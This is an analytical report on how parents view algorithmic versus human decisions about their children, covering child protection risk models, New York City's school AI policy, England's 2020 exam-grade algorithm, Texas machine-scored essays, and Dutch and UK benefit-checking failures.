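Stapleton and colleagues note that Brown's team worked with a child protection agency to help develop a model, and asked people about particular design choices. In their own study, they worked independently of any agency and asked whether anyone should use these models at all. (Chouldechova was an author of both studies.) Stapleton's team held seven online workshops with 35 people, including 14 parents who had been through the system. Many of the others worked in child protection, and some participants were both parents and professionals. Each workshop began with a ten-minute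 explanation of the models.

Of the 32 people who answered a survey question about whether the current models would lead to better outcomes, 19 disagreed, 8 were neutral and 5 agreed. Only one participant said they trusted the agencies to make unbiased decisions, while 26 said they did not. After one mother called a domestic violence hotline for help, the agency investigated her and removed her child. She thought a risk model would be one more thing to fight: "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". Having a caseworker check the score would not reassure her, because she fears the caseworker's decision.

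This mother also avoided the mistake that Das found among English parents. She said, "Computers don't make decisions; people make decisions and program the computers". Parents may find it easier to see the people behind the software after a long fight with the agency that uses it.

Five participants said that agencies should not fully automate decisions. The study's table of participants lists them as two doctoral students who study public algorithms, an attorney, a therapist and an agency administrator. None of the 14 parents raised the point. The researchers recorded who raised it but did not take a vote, so the parents' silence doesn't mean they wanted full automation. But keeping a human in charge was apparently not what these parents thought of first.

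One of the doctoral students did not want to leave the decision to the tool, but wondered whether letting a caseworker override it was also a form of bias. A caseworker admitted to overriding an older checklist "all the time" to get a faster and more intrusive response. Other staff feared that colleagues would blame them if they disagreed with a model and a child then died. A worker with that fear has a strong reason to override low scores and leave high ones alone, but a wrongly flagged family needs a reviewer who is willing to override a high score.

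Many of the alternatives participants proposed would change the people or the system instead of the software. Participants wanted agencies to train staff better, give them fewer cases and let teams make decisions. Some pointed to the cost of building the models and training staff to use them, and wanted that money to go directly to families. Others would keep the data but use it to evaluate the agencies. The head of one private agency, herself a former foster child, argued that six cases on the same family show that the system failed to help six times. Two participants suggested software that would advise people legally required to report suspected abuse, such as teachers, when *not* to report a family.

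Participants disagreed about whether to abolish the system or reform it. All four participants in one workshop, who worked in child protection, thought abolishing it was the best solution. Several parents who were very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it instead. A few people thought the models could reduce individual workers' bias until larger reforms came.

The sample leaned towards critics. Stapleton and colleagues recruited more than a third of the participants through an organisation for affected parents, which also trains parent advocates, and they say that they side with the families. They also acknowledge recruiting few people who had been in foster care, who might have worried more about the children that an agency fails to protect.

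A human check can still help a family under investigation. In two of the British cases, a court returned children whom social workers had removed. The court had power over the outcome and was separate from the service that had made the mistake. But by then one of the children had suffered sexual abuse in local authority care, which no later review could undo.

### Children with long-term illnesses

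Parents of children with long-term illnesses may instead struggle to get enough of a professional's time. For *Between Hope and Skepticism*, Shamsi, Namnabati and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 parents and 15 health workers in rural Iran between March and August 2024. The children had conditions such as diabetes, asthma and epilepsy. Specialists were far away, care could be ruinously expensive, and many mothers felt isolated.

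The parents were sceptical about AI that makes decisions on its own. But some uses for AI also came up in the interviews, including software that predicts symptoms so that treatment can start early, chatbots that give guidance in an emergency, and remote consultations that save a long journey. The seriousness of the situation probably doesn't fully explain which uses were welcome, since they included help in an emergency. A parent who gets a warning or a chatbot's advice can still go to the clinic, whereas software that changes a child's medication by itself doesn't leave the parent that choice.

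Some of the enthusiasm for AI may have been for easier access to doctors, because the study's definition of AI included remote consultation platforms. A mother who welcomes one of those may simply want to talk to a specialist without travelling all day.

Shamsi and colleagues recommend introducing AI through Iran's community health workers, the Behvarz, who train for two to three years and visit families at home. Ten of the 15 health workers in the study were Behvarz and had some interest in this conclusion. Health workers also worried about losing their clinical authority, a reason for keeping a human in charge that parents would not give. But a Behvarz who knows the child is close to the kind of reviewer people in the experiments seemed to want. An American caseworker also visits the home and may know the family just as well, but she can start the process of removing the child.

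### How common these views are

Thirty interviews are enough to hear most of the common reasons. If a share *p* of parents would mention a concern and a researcher picks *n* parents at random, the chance of hearing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one parent in ten would mention a concern, there is about a 96% chance that it will come up at least once in 30 interviews. Shamsi and colleagues checked for new themes directly and found no major ones after the 30th of their 35 interviews. But a concern that half of all parents share would also almost certainly come up, so we can't tell much about how common a concern is from hearing it in interviews.

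Counting the parents who raise a concern is also a poor guide to how common it is. Five of 23 is 22%, but even with a random sample of that size, the true share who avoid services could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. This sample was not random, since the researchers recruited parents largely through family support services and voluntary organisations. The NatCen survey is a better guide, and fewer than 35% of its parents felt confident that they would not avoid a service that joined up information about their family. The rest must include some who were merely unsure, and it is easier to imagine avoiding a hospital than to avoid one when a child is sick.

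Interviews better distinguish opinions that a survey would combine. Nandini wants somebody to read about her daughter's circumstances, and Bert wants somebody who can tell how hard a child has worked. The American mother who lost her child wants the people who already make the decisions to answer for them.

Many of the parents Das spoke to expected to feel differently about algorithms when their infants became teenagers, and she argues that researchers should follow families for years instead of interviewing them once.

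## Public consultations

In a public consultation, an authority publishes a plan and anyone can comment on it before a deadline. Respondents therefore select themselves, instead of being chosen by researchers as they would be for an interview or survey. Most feel strongly about the plan, and some heard about it from a campaign that also suggested what to write. Officials then sort the comments into themes, summarise them, and decide how much of the summary to publish.

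A consultation is a poor way to find out how many parents hold a view. Its advantage is that parents are responding to a real plan that they may still be able to change. Parents in New York City helped change one in 2026.

### New York's first draft

New York City Public Schools, the largest school system in the United States, released draft guidance on AI on 24 March 2026 and gave the public 45 days to comment. The guidance sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colour. Recommended uses included brainstorming and scheduling, while prohibited uses included grading, behaviour monitoring, counselling, and working out what special provision a pupil with a disability should get (New York City Public Schools, 2026). According to BetaNYC, a local civic technology group, the red category covered any decision about a pupil, including discipline.

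These were human-only decisions, a stricter rule than the human check that most adults in the British imaging survey wanted.

The draft was less clear about placement. In *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* (2026), the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy complained that one bullet point ruled out using AI to place pupils, while another allowed teachers or students to override a placement. The two contradict each other, because the second provides for human review of decisions that the first bars AI from making. The coalition also asked how anyone could override a decision without knowing that AI had made it. The same objection applies to any appeal system that relies on parents to complain.

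The draft covered pupils' own use of AI only briefly. It put such use in the yellow category, which let schools experiment with caution, and this became the main dispute.

### About 2,500 parents

The city had received more than 6,000 comments by the 8 May deadline, 48% from educators and 42% (about 2,500) from parents, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails*. BetaNYC gives a later total of 6,500, which would include about 2,700 comments from parents if the proportions stayed the same.

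The city's announcement of its final policy, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), describes nearly 600,000 pupils as two-thirds of total enrolment, so the schools have about 900,000 pupils. If the average family has 1.5 children in these schools (a guess), there are about 600,000 families, and the share that commented is

2,500 / 600,000 ≈ 0.4%

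or one family in 240. With one child per family the share would be 0.3%, and with two it would be 0.6%. The true share is lower if both parents in some families wrote, or if some parents wrote twice.

With so few replies, a small difference in people's willingness to write can change the result completely. If a share *p* of families opposes AI in schools, and opponents are *k* times as likely to comment as everyone else, the share of comments from opponents is

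*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose only 30% of families are opposed, but 1% of them write in, compared with 0.1% of the others. The city then gets about 2,200 comments from parents, and 81% of them are hostile. It would get a similar set of comments if 81% of families were opposed and all families were equally likely to write.

The comments also did not all come from parents working independently. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy invited people to borrow its points for the city's feedback form, add their own, or use a ready-made sentence that began "I urge you to implement a 2-year moratorium". People who paste that sentence may mean every word of it, but an official who sorts comments by theme will find privacy, cognitive development, creativity, mental health and the environment in every copy, and will not find grading or placement, because the sentence doesn't mention them.

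The city does not appear to have published an analysis of the comments, so the public cannot tell how many of them used the coalition's wording or how many parents wrote in favour of AI.

The campaign also had a petition for a two-year pause. It had about 1,500 signatures in March, according to BetaNYC, and more than 3,000 by the time the chancellor responded. Signing takes less effort than commenting, a petition does not record disagreement, and the signatories did not have to be parents.

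### "We missed the mark"

After the comment period, Kamar Samuels, the city's schools chancellor, told an audience at a teacher training college that "we missed the mark". Chalkbeat reports that he had first thought school communities were afraid of the technology. The feedback convinced him that they were angry and distrusted institutions, the city's data security and education technology companies.

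New York City Public Schools said it had developed its draft guidance on AI in close partnership with several groups, including a working group on data privacy. But the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy says officials did not let the working group's members comment on the text before its release. It also says officials refused to name the AI products already in schools because of non-disclosure agreements with the companies.

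The city had promised final guidance by June but missed that date. On 2 September, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Samuels announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The table compares the draft with the campaign's demands and the final policy.

| Use of AI | March draft | Campaigners' demand | September policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading and other decisions about pupils | Prohibited, but unclear on placement | Complained that the rules on placement conflicted | Prohibited, including placement and promotion |
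| Generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade | Allowed with caution | Two-year pause | One-year pause, with exceptions such as assistive technology |
| Generative AI for high school pupils | Allowed with caution | Two-year pause | Five small pilots and some career courses |

The first draft already included human-only decisions, but opposition still grew, so they were not enough to satisfy the people who objected. Chancellor Samuels confirmed in September that the guidance to teachers had not changed since March, according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). The rules for pupils did change.

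These parents may still care who grades their children. The city had already banned AI grading, and people rarely write to defend a rule that nobody is threatening. The ban seems to have played little part in the argument. BetaNYC even claims that the March guidelines "restricted nothing", although the same post lists the uses they prohibit. Some parents may also have read the ban and not believed it, given how little they trusted the city. To find out how much parents value human-only decisions, the city would have had to publish a draft that let software grade essays with a teacher checking the scores, and then count the objections.

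It is also hard to say how much the comments themselves achieved. BetaNYC, whose director is himself a public school parent, writes that "parents forced this". Council member Rita Joseph credited petitions and full inboxes, while another council member, Lincoln Restler, said he had received dozens of complaints the year before about young children talking to AI programs to learn to read. Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like* (2026), an essay by a researcher who has studied education technology at Harvard and MIT, points out that no important new research appeared between March and September, and attributes the change to politics. That is probably right, but a consultation is part of politics, and a few thousand parents can worry a mayor even if they are a tiny share of families.

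### Where a parent can take a complaint

On its current policy page, New York City Public Schools bars AI from grading, behaviour monitoring, "placement, promotion, graduation, and other decisions about students". It tells parents with questions about AI tools to contact the principal. Parents can take concerns to the school, its School Leadership Team or their Community Education Council. The city says families also have a voice in policy through these bodies.

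The page describes no separate appeal. BetaNYC also found no such appeal and no directory of the AI used at each school. According to BetaNYC, the state comptroller reported in August that the city had no formal way for the public to raise concerns about its AI tools.

Suppose a mother suspects her son's teacher of pasting his essay into a chatbot and copying down the grade. The city forbids this, but its policy does not say who must investigate, how soon, or what happens to the grade in the meantime. The school may have an ordinary procedure for disputed grades, which she could use if she can show that something went wrong. A Community Education Council can argue for a better policy, but that won't get the essay marked again. When a reporter asked whether anything would hold teachers accountable, Mamdani replied that he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the rules.

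A ban on AI decisions makes appeals against them unnecessary only if schools obey it and can tell which products it covers. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC's AI ban confusion*, New York City said in September that more than 38 products had AI features that broke its new rules, but several companies insisted that officials had listed theirs by mistake. New York City Public Schools describes AI as systems that do things like finding patterns, making predictions or creating content. A program that assigns school places from families' ranked choices does none of these, so the ban may not cover it.

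An Education Department source told the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (*紐約師生反高中AI試點 籲擴大校園禁令*) that high schools in the pilots would notify parents in writing before using a pilot tool, and that parents could ask for alternative work with the same learning goals.

### Too strict or too lenient

The Vital City essay calls the new limits too restrictive, mainly for older pupils. It recommends that every older high school pupil use an advanced AI model with a teacher's guidance, even if only to criticise it, but admits that this position isn't really based on science either. In Education Week's *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say* (2026), Julie Kuzma, a school technology coach in Virginia, distinguishes between a child who sees inappropriate images on a chatbot and one who illustrates a book project with a program designed for children. A broad ban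 treats both cases the same way. She would first ask parents exactly what worries them, which a petition for a moratorium doesn't reveal.

Many campaigners think the policy is too weak. Kelly Clancy, who leads Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, told Education Week that a one-year pause was not enough. Twenty-four students, teachers and activists rallied in October to extend the pause to high schools, and a pupil presented a petition with more than 1,000 signatures.

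Nearly all the disagreement is about what pupils use. Neither the Vital City essay nor Kuzma's example supports letting software grade or place pupils, so reserving these decisions for humans may be the least controversial part of the policy.

Florida took a different approach in September 2026. Education Week reports that schools there must tell parents which AI learning tools they plan to use and in which courses, and each parent then chooses between the AI tool and an alternative without AI. Officials don't need to guess from a consultation what most parents want, because each family decides for itself. But this approach suits an AI reading tutor better than school placement, where one family can't opt out without affecting the others.

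### The English consultation on exam grades

In 2020, the pandemic closed schools in England and the government cancelled that summer's exams. Ofqual, the exam regulator, proposed that schools submit the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and rank the pupils in each subject. Exam boards would then adjust the grades statistically, a step Ofqual called standardisation. Ofqual consulted on the details for two weeks in April, before any pupil had received a grade this way.

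Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) reports 12,623 responses, of which 4,325 came from people who described themselves as parents or carers. This was the largest group, ahead of 3,849 teachers who answered in a personal capacity. Ofqual did not verify these descriptions, and 78 responses were submitted as coming from teachers' unions or similar groups, far more than it thought plausible. It also said that the responses did not necessarily represent the public or any group.

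Unlike New York, Ofqual published detailed results. The table shows those for its proposals on appeals.

| Proposal | All respondents: agree / disagree | Parents and carers: agree | Schools and colleges: agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal against a school's professional judgement | 44% / 40% | 24% at most | 69% |
| No challenge to a pupil's place in the ranking | 50% / 38% | not reported separately | 91% |
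| No appeal against the procedure a school used | 38% / 45% | 16% | 65% |
| Only schools, not pupils, can appeal to exam boards | 47% / 42% | about 23% at most | over 65% |
| Schools can appeal if an exam board used the wrong data | 90% / 4% | similar to all respondents | similar to all respondents |

The first three proposals concern decisions made by teachers rather than software. Critics of automated grading usually ask for a teacher who knows the pupil to decide the grade, and these parents already had that, at least before standardisation. Most of them still did not accept that the teacher's decision should be final. Those who gave reasons often mentioned bias or favouritism. One parent asked what would protect pupils "against favouritism (or its opposite)", and a pupil wrote that teachers dislike some people. Distrust of machines therefore does not fully explain the demand for appeals.

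Schools and teachers worried about pressure. One teacher expected "manipulation and protracted pressure from some parents" if appeals were possible, and thought schools would submit more cautious grades as a result. This resembles the finding by Lyons and her colleagues that people like human reviewers partly because they can influence them. Rankings make the problem worse, since a pupil who moves up pushes somebody else down. A few parents agreed with the schools for this reason, including one who feared that others would "game" the appeals and lower the grades of other people's children.

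The totals for all respondents mean very little when the groups disagree this much. On appeals against a school's procedure, 16% of parents and 58% of teachers supported Ofqual's proposal. If parents make up a share *s* of a group containing only parents and teachers, its overall support is

16*s* + 58(1 − *s*) per cent

Support is 44% with two teachers for every parent but 30% with two parents for every teacher, even if nobody changes their mind. The 42-point gap between teachers and parents is more informative than the total, because only a very odd pattern of self-selection could produce a gap that large if the two groups really held the same views.

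The wording probably did not cause the gap either. To support most kinds of appeal, a parent had to *disagree* with a statement that Ofqual should not provide for them. Some people will have misread that, but a general tendency to agree with statements would have made parents' opposition look smaller.

Parents were much less hostile to the statistical step. Of those who answered, 56% agreed that Ofqual should write standardisation into its rules for the exam boards, and 9% disagreed. About a third took neither side, perhaps because few parents could judge a proposal to "incorporate the standardisation approach into our regulatory framework". Parents could not yet see how the method would affect their own child's grade, so approval in April was a poor guide to how people would feel about the results.

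Potential Plus UK, a charity for children with high learning potential, surveyed its families and based a single submission on their answers. In a count of responses, one submission from a charity has less weight than two from parents who pasted the same sentence, even if the charity consulted hundreds of families. Ofqual says it read every response in full, so a well-argued submission could still have had more influence than a count would suggest.

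An authority that holds a consultation is free to decide against the majority of respondents. Ofqual's *Consultation decisions* (2020) reports that its board made its first two decisions, on younger pupils and private candidates, on 4 May, only five days after the consultation closed. Ofqual's *Summer 2021 Consultation Analysis* (2020) records 28,972 responses to a further consultation in July on how to adapt the 2021 exams, but it dealt with matters such as exam content and timetables.

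### Consultations with few parents

England's Department for Education asked for evidence about generative AI between June and August 2023 and received 567 responses, mostly from people working in education. The department's *Generative AI in education* (2023) classifies respondents by job and employer. School leaders made up 32% and teachers 20%. Some respondents must have had children, but there is no category for parents, and the department did not report their views separately.

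Most respondents to the call for evidence were optimistic about AI in education, and 78% had used generative AI in an educational setting or worked at an institution that had. They wanted AI to support teachers without replacing them, though some teachers were already experimenting with automated marking. Six months later, the department's random panel of parents was more negative about AI marking than these respondents, most of whom were early adopters.

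The department acknowledged that respondents had selected themselves and that it had aimed to summarise the main views rather than count how many people held each one. That is reasonable for collecting ideas, but it makes words like "many" and "some" in the summary hard to interpret. The summary also reports that education technology companies were especially likely to call for wider public engagement to calm anxiety about AI and to stress the continuing importance of human teachers. Those that sell AI to schools have an obvious interest in parents hearing that message.

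The House of Commons Education Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Department for Education, opened an inquiry in February 2026 into AI and education technology, including their use in assessment and children's digital rights. The committee accepted written evidence until 10 April, then questioned 23 witnesses in three sessions between July and October (Education Committee, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, 2026). The witnesses included academics, a teachers' union, two exam boards and the head of Ofqual, but the committee listed none as representing a parents' organisation. Parents could have sent written evidence, although the committee does not look at individual cases or complaints.

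In September, the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, said schools "urgently need" a framework for AI, according to Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026). By early November, the committee had not listed a report on its inquiry page. A briefing by POST, Parliament's science and technology office, lists six questions for policymakers about AI in schools, on subjects such as inequality, long-term research and how to buy AI tools. None is about who should make decisions about pupils or how families could challenge those decisions.

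## Disputed decisions on exam grades and family benefits

When a decision goes against their child, parents can appeal, protest, ring the office, pay for a second opinion or give up. Disputes leave some record of what parents did and what it achieved. These parents had more at stake than people who answer a survey or comment on a plan, but they are less typical, because only families with a bad result have anything to dispute.

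### Exam grades in England, 2020

To replace the cancelled exams, teachers sent in a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual then gave a school's past results in the subject more weight than the teachers' grades. In effect, it used the past results to set how many pupils at a school could get each grade, and the ranking to decide which pupils got them.

For a large class, the share of pupils who received a particular grade was roughly

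*C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *C* is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got that grade. National figures give *q*, the share one would expect in this year's class from its pupils' earlier exam results, and *p*, the same expectation for the earlier classes. The last term, *r*, is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

Suppose a chemistry class has 20 pupils, all with earlier results, so *r* is 1. Nobody at the school has got an A* in chemistry in recent years. This year's class is slightly stronger, mainly because of one exceptional pupil, Amina.

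| Grade | Past share (*C*) | Adjustment (*q* − *p*) | New share | Pupils, rounded | Teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +2 points | 2% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 10% | +3 points | 13% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 25% | 0 | 25% | 5 | 6 |
| C | 35% | 0 | 35% | 7 | 6 |
| D | 20% | −5 points | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| E | 10% | 0 | 10% | 2 | 0 |

Nationally, let's say, 40% of pupils with earlier results like Amina's get an A*. That adds 0.4 of an A* to a class of 20, which rounds to none. Amina is first in the ranking, so she gets an A, the same grade as the pupil in third place. It makes no difference how far ahead of the others she is, because a ranking records only the order. At the other end, two pupils get an E although their teachers expected a D, because a tenth of earlier pupils got an E. In total, 10 of the 20 end up with a lower grade than their teachers gave them, and nobody with a higher one.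 (The example leaves out a final step that kept national results close to those of earlier years.)

Amina would have done better in a very small class. Ofqual considered the statistics unreliable for classes of about five pupils or fewer, so it let the teachers' grades stand. For somewhat larger classes, it combined the two. Private schools benefited more often because they had more small classes. Improving schools lost out because Ofqual decided not to account for their improvement, citing the risk of unfairness. Schools Week later published emails from 2020 in which one writer warned that the method would judge pupils on their school's record "and not on individual merit".

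An appeal would not have helped Amina. Pupils could not challenge their teachers' grades or rankings, and only the school could appeal to the exam board. The school had to show that the board had used the wrong data or misapplied the method, or, under a late concession, that something unusual made the school's past results a poor guide. Amina's data were right and the board had followed the method. Families also could not have prepared a case in advance, because Ofqual told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* that it would publish the precise details only on results day.

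A-level results came out on 13 August 2020, and nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education and in other cities. The government had promised on 11 August that schools could use mock exam results in appeals. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the method, and pupils received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

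The protests therefore won a reversal in four days that individual appeals could not have won, and it also covered pupils whose families would never have complained. But the correction was generous rather than accurate. About 38% of A-level grades were now A or A*, up from about 25% the year before, and later applicants had to compete with pupils who held these grades.

Many placards at the protests attacked the algorithm, but most parents in Ofqual's consultation had not wanted teachers' decisions to be final either. The protests were therefore not clearly a vote for human judgement. A pupil whose teacher had been unfair could have gained nothing from the reversal, because the teacher's grade and the algorithm's grade could both be too low. Those pupils had less reason to march, so the protests don't show how many there were.

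### Machine-scored essays in Texas

Pupils in Texas write essays and shorter answers in state tests called STAAR. Since December 2023, software has given most of these answers their first score. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the agency trains the software on answers that people have already marked. The agency requires the software to match human scorers' marks as often as those scorers match one another's.

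At least 25% of the answers then go to a person, whose score replaces the software's. These include unusual answers and those on the border between two scores. People score all the answers in the Spanish version. The agency estimated that using only people to score the redesigned test would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

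A parent who disagrees with a score must go through the school district, which can ask for a person to mark the answer again. The parent doesn't have to prove anything. According to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, the district pays $50 if the score does not improve and nothing if it does. An official told San Antonio Report that she thought the fee was meant to stop districts from sending every test back. The agency says the fee predates its use of the software.

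The Dallas Morning News collected these figures on the tests that districts sent back:

| Tests sent for rescoring | Number | Share with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| All Texas, 2025 (agency still reviewing) | about 21,600 | 28% |
| Dallas, 2024 | over 4,600 | about 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas third grade only, 2025 | about 450 | 85% |
| Alpine, a small West Texas district, 2025 | 79 | about 37% |

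Some of these changes mattered a lot to the children. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 scores went up, and seven pupils who had failed their English test turned out to have passed. One of them could stay in the basketball team's training period instead of taking a remedial class.

Texas pupils took more than 3 million reading tests that year, and districts sent back about 0.7% of them for a second look. Nearly 6,200 scores went up, which is 28% of the tests sent back and 0.2% of all tests. The 28% cannot be applied to all essays, because the appeals do not show how many of the other tests would also have gained. The share for all tests could be anywhere from 0.2%, if none of the others would have gained, to over 99%, if all of them would have.

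The agency says districts typically choose tests with a reasonable chance of a higher score. They would not have to choose especially well to produce the observed rate of 28%. If 5% of all tests deserved a higher score, districts would reach that rate by being about seven times as likely to submit one of those tests as any other.

The rule that scores can't go down also inflates the rate. Suppose a second marker disagrees with the first on four essays in ten, scoring two higher and two lower. The state raises two scores and leaves the rest alone, so 20% of scores "improve" even if the first marker was perfectly fair. The agency made a similar point to Alpine's superintendent, saying that requests covered answers marked by people as well as by machine, and that the changes came from the difficulty of judging writing.

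A Texas appeals court took much the same view in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the software and a person agreed, but not which of them was right.

In Dallas, nearly 40% of third-grade scores rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale, and scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests sent in across the state. Ordinary disagreement between markers should not produce so many large increases. A fault in how the software handled that year's third-grade question seems more likely. To settle the matter, people would have to re-mark a random sample of third-grade essays.

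The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that an annual review of more than 1.6 million exams had raised the scores of about 27,200, or 1.7%. The reviewers looked at very short typed answers, such as "ferst" for "first". The essay-scoring software had marked none of these answers, so the figures don't show how accurate it is.

Texas no longer relies only on requests to rescore essays. Since the December 2025 tests, the state has automatically rescored an essay if the pupil is within one point of the next performance level, according to Texas Education Agency (2026). A new law requires this kind of rescoring only from the 2027–28 school year. Districts can still ask for other essays to be rescored. The automatic rescores will give a better estimate of the error rate than the appeals did, at least for pupils near a boundary, because nobody picks the essays because their scores look wrong.

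### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

A review can find a fault in a family's file and still leave the family with a ruinous decision, as happened to Dutch parents who claimed childcare benefit. The Dutch state paid a large part of families' childcare costs in advance and checked the claims later. The tax authority used software to find mistakes in the claims. According to an executive summary from the University of Antwerp, it also used a self-learning risk model to choose which parents' claims officials should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examined this model, which treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

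An official reviewed each claim that the model picked out, but was not shown why it had scored highly. With no particular suspicion to check, the obvious approach was to search the file for anything wrong, and a year of childcare contracts, invoices and bank transfers will often contain some small fault.

Parents who underpaid their share of childcare costs even slightly could have to repay the whole year's benefit. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The state pays 90%, or €9,000, and she owes the nursery the other €1,000 but pays only €900. Under a proportionate rule, she would be entitled to 90% of the €9,900 the nursery received, which is €8,910, and would repay €90. The tax authority held that a parent who had not paid her full share had no right to any benefit for that year, so she would have to repay all €9,000.

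According to the Antwerp summary, the authority demanded an average of €27,500 to €30,000 from parents, often with late fees, and refused to let them pay in instalments. The AI Incident Database reproduces a news report about one mother, Leysner, who was a student with three children under six when she got a bill for more than €100,000. She assumed it was a mistake. The dispute lasted nine years, during which she became depressed and separated from the children's father.

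Parents could object to the tax authority and then go to court, and many did, though often without seeing their whole file. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Independent human reviewers had full power over the outcome but upheld the decisions because they thought the law required it.

For this reason the scandal is weaker evidence about algorithms than its reputation suggests. In *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty International itself describes the risk model as a small but important part of the affair. Officials used the model to help choose which parents to check, and its selections were discriminatory. But if officials had picked parents by lottery, a mother with a €100 shortfall would still have had to repay everything.

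The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, which is about what the average parent had been told to repay. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them. To claim losses above €30,000, parents who spent years failing to prove that they were not fraudsters must go through a further procedure and show what they lost.

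### Child Benefit and flight records in the UK

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents don't normally have to reconfirm their claim until the child is 16, so HMRC can go on paying for years after a family has moved abroad. In 2025 it looked for these families by comparing Child Benefit claims with passenger records from the Home Office, the interior ministry. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives a full account of what followed.

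The passenger records had known flaws. They included people who had booked a flight but stayed at home, and at first they left out ferries and trains. A family that flew out of Belfast and came back through Dublin seemed never to have returned. HMRC knew that the records alone could not show where a family lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the parent still had a job in the UK, which removed 527 of 4,183 cases.

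HMRC made three changes before it expanded the scheme in August 2025:

- It dropped the payroll check at the start, because the experienced staff were not available and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- It sent parents who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter with 73 questions.
- It used travel records from the past five years instead of the past 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the expansion had begun.

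By October, HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 families. The first letter told parents the money had already stopped and gave them a month to prove they lived in the UK. The standard evidence was return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. If parents didn't reply, HMRC ended their claim.

Some parents had to prove that they had never taken a trip. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* reports that Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but cancelled it because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to her about the trip two years later, and she could not have sent a return ticket for a journey she never made. Simon Pilbrow did take a five-day family holiday in Vienna and flew both ways through Heathrow, but HMRC said it had no record of his return, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently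 reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making. Its staff stopped each payment and judged the evidence parents sent. On that account, a person took part in all 23,794 decisions, but without the payroll records that would have shown thousands of them to be wrong. Parents could ask HMRC to reconsider and then appeal, but neither step restored payments while they waited.

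The official count of wrongly stopped payments has changed several times. In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that it had resumed 17,048 payments, or 72%, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). In March it reduced the share of wrong suspensions to around 60%, as reported in The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The National Audit Office's figures from April are the most detailed:

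| Outcome by April 2026 | Families | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, confirmed from payroll records | 5,327 | 22% |
| Eligible, confirmed in other ways | 8,829 | 37% |
| Not eligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Not yet settled | 628 | 3% |

These figures have errors in both directions. HMRC eventually let parents confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so some of the 59% may not have been entitled to the money. The 38% may include eligible parents who never answered the letter, and The Detail reports that about 14% of refusals in the pilot were reversed on appeal. Still, the errors would have to be very large for the scheme to look well targeted.

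After newspapers and MPs took up the cases in mid-October, HMRC reacted fairly quickly. By early November it had stopped opening new cases, brought back a simpler payroll check, and begun restoring some payments automatically. It had finished 76% of the eligible families' cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. That left about 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year, some of them for payments that had stopped in the autumn.

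HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a new procedure. It now checks payroll records first, and its travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. Parents have a month to reply, during which HMRC continues to pay them, and it asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends the payment and allows another month before making a final decision. It began with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled each one.

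Payroll records don't cover parents who are self-employed or live on benefits, and these parents make up most of the cases, according to The Detail. An adviser complained that a month is short when HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive.

### Who bears the loss and who must prove the error

The four disputes differ widely in how much damage a wrong decision could do before somebody corrected it.

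| Dispute | Who bears the loss in the meantime | What the family or school must show |
|---|---|---|
| English grades, 2020 | The pupil, who may miss a university place | That the exam board used wrong data or misapplied the method |
| Texas essays | The pupil, who keeps the lower score for some weeks | Nothing, but the district risks $50 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | The parent, who must repay everything at once | That there was no fault, often without seeing the whole file |
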